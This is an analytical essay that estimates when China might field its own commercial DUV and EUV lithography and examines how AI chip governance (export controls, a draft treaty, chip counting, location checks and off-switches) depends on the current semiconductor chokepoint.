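China can also get knowledge that isn't public. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China. ASML said the employee's theft was unlikely to be material to its business. People probably matter more than files, because much of the skill isn't written down. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, brought engineers with him to SMIC and helped turn it into a global competitor.

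The product-based dates already reflect the project's use of hired engineers and salvaged parts, so subtracting years for these would count them twice. Without them, the Shenzhen prototype would not compare with ASML's tools of 2006 to 2008, and China would start from an earlier point on ASML's timetable. The project also can't openly buy new parts of the same kind, because ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss company that makes the mirrors.

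The Chinese government can pay for work that no private investor would. Its main chip fund, the Big Fund, has $48 billion to spend in its third phase, and lithography is an explicit target. Demand is also more certain than it was for ASML, which at first sold only tens of EUV machines a year, mostly for making phone chips. China could use more than 100 a year for AI. But Chinese toolmakers were already getting more money than they could spend well in 2021, so the fund may save less time than its size suggests.

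Suppliers are China's biggest handicap. Unlike Zeiss and TRUMPF, many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. The problem affects DUV too. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype laser for 90 nm and 65 nm-class lithography machines, generations behind what an immersion machine for 28 nm chips needs, according to Tom's Hardware. A lithography machine also needs a coater track, which spreads photoresist on the wafer and develops it after exposure. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of that market in 2022. Its Chinese rival Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, a Chinese photoresist maker, thinks mass production of the country's most important advanced photoresists is five years away.

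Chipmakers' reluctance to use domestic machines used to be just as serious an obstacle. Export controls and government pressure have largely overcome it for DUV, since SMIC now tests Chinese machines. But SMIC has less experience than TSMC, which worked so closely with ASML on EUV that a TSMC director described them as "one team". If a wafer comes out badly, SMIC's engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused the problem. Low yields also leave them fewer good wafers to learn from. Huawei's involvement may be another obstacle. According to American Affairs, other Chinese chip companies are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, and they may not want a toolmaker linked to Huawei to see their production data.

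China could also try using a particle accelerator as the light source. Tsinghua University has reportedly received money for a test site for its accelerator in Xiongan, near Beijing. An American company, xLight, is developing an accelerator to supply light to ASML's machines. If such a source worked, China could avoid the difficult laser and tin system, but it would still need the mirrors, stage, masks and photoresist.

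China's advantages help most in reaching a prototype, while its weaknesses matter more afterwards, when the machine has to be accurate and reliable every day. If known designs and state support cut a third from the product-based intervals, commercial EUV would arrive in 2033 or 2034. If weak suppliers and inexperienced chipmakers added a third, it would arrive between 2041 and 2044. The late 2030s therefore remain a reasonable central estimate for EUV. The early 2030s are more plausible for DUV than the late 2030s, because China has more of the parts and a chipmaker is already testing the machines.

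### Did the machines of July 2026 refute the forecast?

Five weeks after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun making immersion DUV machines. The project had already taken into account Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production by 2027, so the report didn't refute its forecast. It expected Yuliangsheng's machine to resemble ASML's 2009 model, able to make 28 nm chips but still some way from high-volume 7 nm production. DIGITIMES also describes the new machines as part of a 28 nm programme.

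The news makes the earlier half of the range more likely. If Aishengna's 2026 machine matches ASML's 2009 model, the product method gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than before. If it is still at ASML's 2007 level, the method gives 2034 to 2037, a year later than before. Nobody outside the project can tell which level the machine has reached without figures for its alignment and reliability.

Quality may be a bigger obstacle than the number of machines, because 20 accurate, reliable machines could roughly match the low estimate of SMIC's 7 nm output at the end of 2025. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's analysts, who wanted evidence of yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. In Liu's *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026), Paul Triolo,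 an analyst who had been cautious about SMIC's prospects in 2020, said it was very difficult to build machines of this kind that could run around the clock for a year.

The same machines could therefore satisfy one forecast but not another. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) covers the use of immersion machines anywhere before 2028, and its forecast was 80% in late 2025. If Hua Hong used Aishengna's machines to make ordinary 28 nm chips in 2027, the answer would probably be yes, but China could still be years from making AI chips with them.

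### How AI could speed up toolmaking research

AI is the main reason to doubt that ASML's history is a good guide to how long China will take. ASML developed EUV without AI systems that could write software or plan experiments, and Chinese engineers will have better ones every year. The AI Futures Project lists several ways these systems could help but doesn't estimate how many years they could save.

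Software is the easiest part for AI to speed up. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, and the forecasters thought coding agents could already help meaningfully in mid-2026. Accurate printing also depends heavily on software. When features are close to the smallest size the light can print, the image blurs, so engineers use software to calculate a distorted mask pattern that comes out in the right shape on the wafer. Other programs measure how a wafer has stretched or warped and adjust the exposure to compensate. Better programs of this kind could improve a Chinese immersion machine's alignment without changing its lenses. AI may therefore bring forward the date for 7 nm DUV before it affects the date for EUV.

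AI could also reduce the number of physical experiments. Engineers could try thousands of combinations of droplet size and laser timing in a good simulation of a light source, then physically test only the best few. But they need measurements from a real source to know whether the simulation is right. AI could also help inexperienced chipmakers work out which machine is causing a fault, and it could find the useful pages in a large collection of patents or stolen documents.

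Other work has to wait for physical trials. An EUV mirror takes months to make, with repeated polishing and measurement. To learn whether a light source will last a year, engineers have to run it for a long time, though they can test several at once if they have them. A wafer takes months to go through an advanced factory, so engineers see the full effect of a change on yield only a few times a year. Tests of a single layer are much quicker but miss problems that appear later. Automated laboratories could run more trials of photoresists and coatings, but they have to be built and equipped first.

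The time AI could save depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose that ten years of work on EUV remain in 2027, in line with the earliest product-based date of 2037, and that AI makes some of it ten times as fast. If AI can speed up 20% of the work, the total falls to 8.2 years and commercial production starts in 2035. If it can speed up 40%, the total falls to 6.4 years and production starts in 2033. Even infinitely fast AI would leave six years of work in the second case. These percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the tasks happen one after another. If programmers already finish early and wait for the mirrors, faster programming saves no time.

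AI may help a follower such as China more than it helps a pioneer, because Chinese engineers already know that an EUV machine is possible and roughly how each part should perform. They can give an AI system a clear target and check the result, whereas ASML had to decide what to build. China's shortage of AI chips probably won't slow this work much, because designing a machine takes far less computing power than training the largest models.

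ASML can use the same AI methods and has much better data, because its customers run hundreds of EUV machines while the Shenzhen project has one known prototype. AI systems that learn from faults and measurements should be more useful to ASML at first. ASML also invested $1.5 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025, according to an Associated Press headline carried by Metaculus. The investment is only weak evidence of what ASML's engineers do with AI, but they have strong reason to use it.

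Faster progress at ASML would help preserve its lead over China, but it wouldn't delay the first commercial Chinese machine. AI could bring that machine's arrival forward by several years while the gap between China's machines and ASML's stayed the same or grew.

### What would move the dates most

The most important evidence about DUV will come from SMIC's factories. If SMIC used Aishengna's machines for the finest layers of its 7 nm chips and then ordered more, large-scale use by about 2030 would become likely. A published alignment error as small as that of ASML's 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di would also point to an earlier date. If the machines were still printing only coarse layers at the end of 2028, a forecast of the mid-2030s would seem about right. Missing the target of 20 machines in 2027 would matter less, unless it happened because Chinese suppliers couldn't replace Japanese parts.

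The Chinese government's plans determine how hard chipmakers have to try. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that by 2030 China should have stable domestic production at 14 nm and a fully domestic 7 nm line in trial operation. The AI Futures Project thinks this would imply large-scale use of 7 nm-capable machines in the early 2030s. If the government adopted these targets in the detailed policies under its 2026–2030 plan, toolmakers could count on customers even for mediocre machines.

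Announcements of a breakthrough are much weaker evidence. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that rumours of Chinese lithography advances, including claims of 5 nm capability, have circulated for years and proved false. Even a real first chip from the Shenzhen prototype might change little, because ASML's demonstration tools reached that stage 12 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. If the prototype reached it in 2028, as Beijing hopes, the same interval would put 5 nm production in 2040. Industry insiders cited in Köhler's *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (2026) also expect competitive series production to come much later than the first working chips.

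A second EUV machine with Chinese-made mirrors would be far more significant, because it would mean that the project no longer depended on salvaged optics. Progress in light sources would be a good test of whether known designs and AI are saving time. ASML took most of the 2010s to get from one watt to the 250 watts it wanted for production. If a Chinese company went from 15 watts to 250 in two years, and kept the source running for weeks inside a lithography machine, forecasts based on ASML's timetable would have to be several years earlier.

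## What AI governance can do only while the chokepoint lasts

Governments can regulate AI in many ways that don't depend on who makes the chips, such as requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are or making developers report what their models can do. But some of the most ambitious proposals work only if nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories in cooperative countries. Governments could then deny chips to a country, bargain with access to them, count them as they leave the factory, and make chip companies build in checks on where the chips are and what they do. Chinese lithography at commercial scale, which is much more likely in the 2030s than earlier, would weaken some of these tools more than others.

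### Denying, bargaining, counting and checking

Export controls don't need the consent of the country they target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States might be able to control the most advanced AI through its own laws for a while, without an international agreement, if export controls preserved its lead and nobody could steal its models. But this power weakens as China makes more of its own advanced chips.

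A government can also offer chips in return for cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that uses chips this way. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop companies from building AI far smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Normally, only members could buy AI chips. Even members would need special approval to buy chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. A country with another source of chips would have less reason to join.

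*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US government promise chip companies access to export markets if they build certain security features into their products. That promise has value only while foreign customers want American chips.

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would start counting chips at the factories that make the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then track them through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They also point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors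 could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them.

AI chips are harder to recognise than missiles. Scher and colleagues would identify them partly by their large amounts of HBM, but Huawei's 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind of memory. Inspectors who tracked only HBM could miss half of the AI chips that Huawei is making in 2026.

The fourth use is to build checks into the chips. CNAS points out that only a few countries would have to agree for all the most advanced AI chips to include such features. The simplest is a location check. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, which the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the answer takes to arrive. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland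 China. GPS wouldn't work as well, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The servers would be cheap compared with the chips. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, also found the cost feasible, though not trivial. But it warned that location checks have significant shortcomings and would mainly give investigators leads for physical inspections. For example, anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

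In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association publicly called the requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported AI chips, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

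The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require some form of check, which could be periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

### The tools a treaty needs most are the least ready

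*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware, from tools that governments could use now to those that exist only as ideas. The tools for domestic regulation are mostly ready. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long, and they can suspend a customer's account. A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence, and four of the six tools that Ansari considers central to one still need years of research.

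| Tool | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | inspectors visit data centres, factories and chip stores | usable now |
| Supply chain controls | governments restrict chipmaking machines and monitor factories | partly usable now |
| On-chip metering | a circuit counts the operations a chip performs | needs research |
| Proof of training | a developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors rerun parts to see if they match | needs research |
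| Guarantee processor | a second processor in a sealed case monitors everything the AI chip sends and receives | needs research |
| Off-switch | the chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its coded licence | needs research |

These features would take up little of a chip. One off-switch design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker can't disable them all in one place. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. But Ansari thinks they would need to be larger to resist attackers who can learn secret keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt its checks with sudden changes in voltage.

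Security is the main reason these tools aren't ready. Nvidia designed the protections in its current chips for cloud companies whose customers share hardware, not for owners who want to break into their own chips. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, though it would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari is more worried that a state would add a hidden weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. A treaty might not need tamper-proof chips, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. Inspectors already rely on this principle at nuclear sites, where they have more than 23,000 seals in place.

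Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of the published research, and they probably make a treaty look further away than it is. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often make up for immature technology. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have continuous access to data centres, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. That would be expensive and intrusive, and governments might refuse to allow it at military sites. Better hardware would make an agreement cheaper and easier to accept, but governments could start one without it.

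### The latest date to start

A hardware feature is useful only once engineers have developed it and most AI chips have it. The latest date to start is therefore the date the chokepoint ends minus the time both steps take.

CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the features secure enough. Ansari adds four years, a figure from the full CNAS report, for the new chips to spread. Scher and colleagues used the same report but raised the development time to between two and five years because they assumed that a capable government would secretly try to cheat. They think companies could add the features to existing chips in one to two years, instead of waiting four years for new chips to replace them, provided that someone was already tracking the existing chips.

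Ansari uses 2032 as a pessimistic date for the end of the chokepoint and 2036 as an optimistic one. The table adds 2039, one of the AI Futures Project's dates for large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines. All dates are for the start of the year unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Years to develop | Years to spread | Latest start if the chokepoint ends in 2032 | In 2036 | In 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
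| Fit to existing chips, fastest | 2 | 1 | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fit to existing chips, slowest | 5 | 2 | 2025 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Build into new chips, fastest | 1.5 | 4 | mid-2026 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |
| Build into new chips, slowest | 5 | 4 | 2023 | 2027 | 2030 |

If the chokepoint ends in 2032, it is already too late to rely on new chips, even at the fastest pace, though fitting the feature to existing chips might still work. If the chokepoint lasts until 2039, even the slowest programme could wait until 2030. Ansari's conclusion that there is "essentially no margin for delay" therefore understates the problem if the chokepoint ends in 2032 and overstates it if the chokepoint ends later.

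The development times all come from one January 2024 report, so they don't confirm each other. Almost two years later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and counted the full two to five years from then. A blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, subtracts about a year because some companies already offer partial solutions, but its author is unsure how secure those solutions are.

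Weaker checks could arrive much sooner. H100s already contain the keys they need for a location check, and Transformer cites an estimate that Nvidia could deploy it in as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several export checks that governments could introduce in about a year. These checks might catch smugglers, but they wouldn't satisfy two governments that expected each other to cheat.

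Chips made after a new rule may provide most of the world's AI computing power in less than four years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, chips made before the rule would provide only a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two.

Those older chips would still matter. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If 1% of that computing power escaped monitoring, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two hours, and complete a training run a hundred times larger in about eight days. Scher and colleagues therefore focus on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

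The chokepoint will end gradually, but the calculation also assumes that it will end all at once. The United States already can't make Huawei build location checks into its chips, even though SMIC prints them on Dutch machines. Once China has its own machines, American law will still apply to Nvidia, but more chips will come from companies that the United States can't compel.

A strict ban on large training runs would already need China's agreement, because Huawei's 2026 output of 0.88 million H100-equivalents is nearly six times the 150,000 in the example above. But a system meant to cover most of the world's AI computing power could leave China out for years, since China makes only about 2.5% of the new supply.

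### Barnett's argument that the option is closing

Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett proposes that governments keep the option of a halt open by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and keeping the supply chain concentrated. People can accept this argument without supporting a halt today.

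Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. New chips come from a few factories, so inspectors know where to start. Chips already in use have many owners, and smuggled ones may not appear in any sales record. Epoch AI's upper estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times its lower one, which supports this view. Every month without a tracking system adds chips that someone would later have to find.

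But a factory can count every chip it makes without knowing who will use them. TSMC knew how many dies it made for Sophgo, but the dies still seem to have reached Huawei. A counting system would have to follow each chip to a data centre and check that it stayed there. Barnett therefore also wants to limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large, easily monitored data centres instead.

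Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous one. Barnett concludes from this that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning. This justifies cheap precautions, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend, because the same argument would apply in any year. Barnett considers the proposed measures relatively cheap. Registering chips probably is cheap, but restricting sales of chipmaking machines costs toolmakers billions and can speed up the growth of Chinese rivals.

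### Cheaper training and models that already exist

Barnett rates the ability to track new chips as difficult to regain once production is no longer concentrated, but advances in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Either development could make control of chips much less useful while the chokepoint was still in place.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because groups that small are very hard to find. Suppose a model takes 100,000 H100s to train at the end of 2026. If the requirement falls threefold a year, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time by about the end of 2034. If it falls 60-fold a year, they could do so by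 about the start of 2029, when China will almost certainly still depend on foreign lithography machines.

At the slow rate, monitoring chips would stop working for that model at about the time when China might have its own machines. At the fast rate, it would stop working years earlier. The most capable models of 2029 would probably still need large clusters, so chip controls could still limit them. But a government trying to prevent one particular capability could run out of time. Barnett and Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Research is far harder to verify than chip production, and the chokepoint does not make it easier.

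Developers may also learn to combine many small groups of chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using computers on different continents. One of these projects exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, which would make it hard to spot from its internet traffic. It isn't clear that these methods can keep up with the largest clusters.

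A dangerous model that already exists is a bigger problem. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Developers save many copies during training, and Barnett notes that no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. Inspectors would then have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere, including chips that companies bought years earlier.

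Controlling new chips would still have some value in that situation. A few chips can run only a few copies of a large model, and some uses may be dangerous only with thousands of copies or very long calculations. Barnett accepts that those uses might need large clusters, which governments would already be watching.

### A second supply chain

If China had a complete chip supply chain, the United States and its allies could no longer deny it chips, but inspectors could still count the chips if China agreed. Advanced chip factories are hard to hide because they are enormous and use a lot of electricity. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nm in 2023. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT might add several more, but probably not hundreds.

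The draft treaty assumes China would help lead the system, so it doesn't depend on allied countries controlling every factory. Scher and colleagues also suggest an arrangement for Taiwan, which isn't a member of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites.

Getting China to agree to inspections would be harder once it had its own lithography machines. Today the United States and its allies could offer chips, memory or lithography machines in exchange. Later they would have to offer something else, such as equal access to factories in Taiwan and Arizona. China might want that access if it also feared what American companies were building. But both sides would then be producers, and neither could cut off the other's supply.

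Inspectors would also find it harder to check what is inside a chip than to count chips. If China promised to build meters or location checks into its processors, other countries would have to trust that the factory had made them as agreed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to confirm this and finds that none gives enough protection by itself. China would have the same doubts about American chips.

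Hardware controls could help create the second supply chain. Transformer reports a worry that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, and Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues instead that broad export bans drive customers to Chinese chips, while location checks would let the United States approve more sales because it could see where the chips went.

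The Action Fund is probably right about location checks for now. Huawei can't make enough chips for China, so few foreign buyers could switch to it in large numbers, and a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is calculating. Off-switches are much riskier. A country that bought chips with one would have to accept that a foreign government could shut down its data centres, and Ansari thinks many countries would refuse. One proposal would require a majority of several governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out the details. Until someone does, a requirement for American-controlled off-switches would give every other country a good reason to pay for an alternative to American chips.

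### If very capable AI arrives before 2030, or after

How long the chokepoint needs to last depends on when AI becomes capable enough for governments to want these controls. One possible threshold is AI that can automate AI research, because progress might then speed up greatly. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for reaching this threshold ranged from 2028 to 2033. In August 2026, Barnett saw no clear sign that AI progress was slowing, so the earlier dates deserve at least as much weight as they did in 2025.

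If such AI arrives in 2028, the chokepoint will almost certainly still exist. China will probably be testing its own immersion machines or using them in small numbers, and Huawei's total output of chips with Chinese memory will probably provide about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. The secure hardware won't be ready, because on the table's estimates a programme started at the beginning of 2027 couldn't finish fitting a feature to existing chips before 2030. Governments would have to rely on export controls, factory records, inspectors and simple location checks. Training inspectors and stopping smuggling would matter more than China's progress in lithography.

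The hardest case to judge is an arrival in 2033, by which time China might have immersion machines good enough for 7 nm chips in large-scale use. The same programme would finish fitting the feature to existing chips between 2030 and 2034, or get it into most chips through replacement between mid-2032 and 2036. The hardware could be in place several years before the chokepoint ends or only after it has ended, so starting a year or two late could decide whether the plan works.

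If very capable AI takes until 2040, unilateral denial will probably have stopped working before governments need it. Governments would have plenty of time to develop the hardware, but Chinese factories would need to use it too. The whole approach could also have become useless because training needs so much less computing power. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, it would drop almost five million-fold between 2026 and 2040, and an ordinary computer could train what takes 100,000 H100s today. This may exaggerate the problem, because if AI takes that long to arrive, training methods are probably also improving more slowly.

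Controls would still be needed after such AI arrived. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to make much smarter AI safe. If an agreement were signed in 2028, the United States and its allies could still withhold chips and machines, which could help bring China into it. But the agreement would have to survive after China could make its own chips and machines, when the chokepoint could no longer keep China in it.
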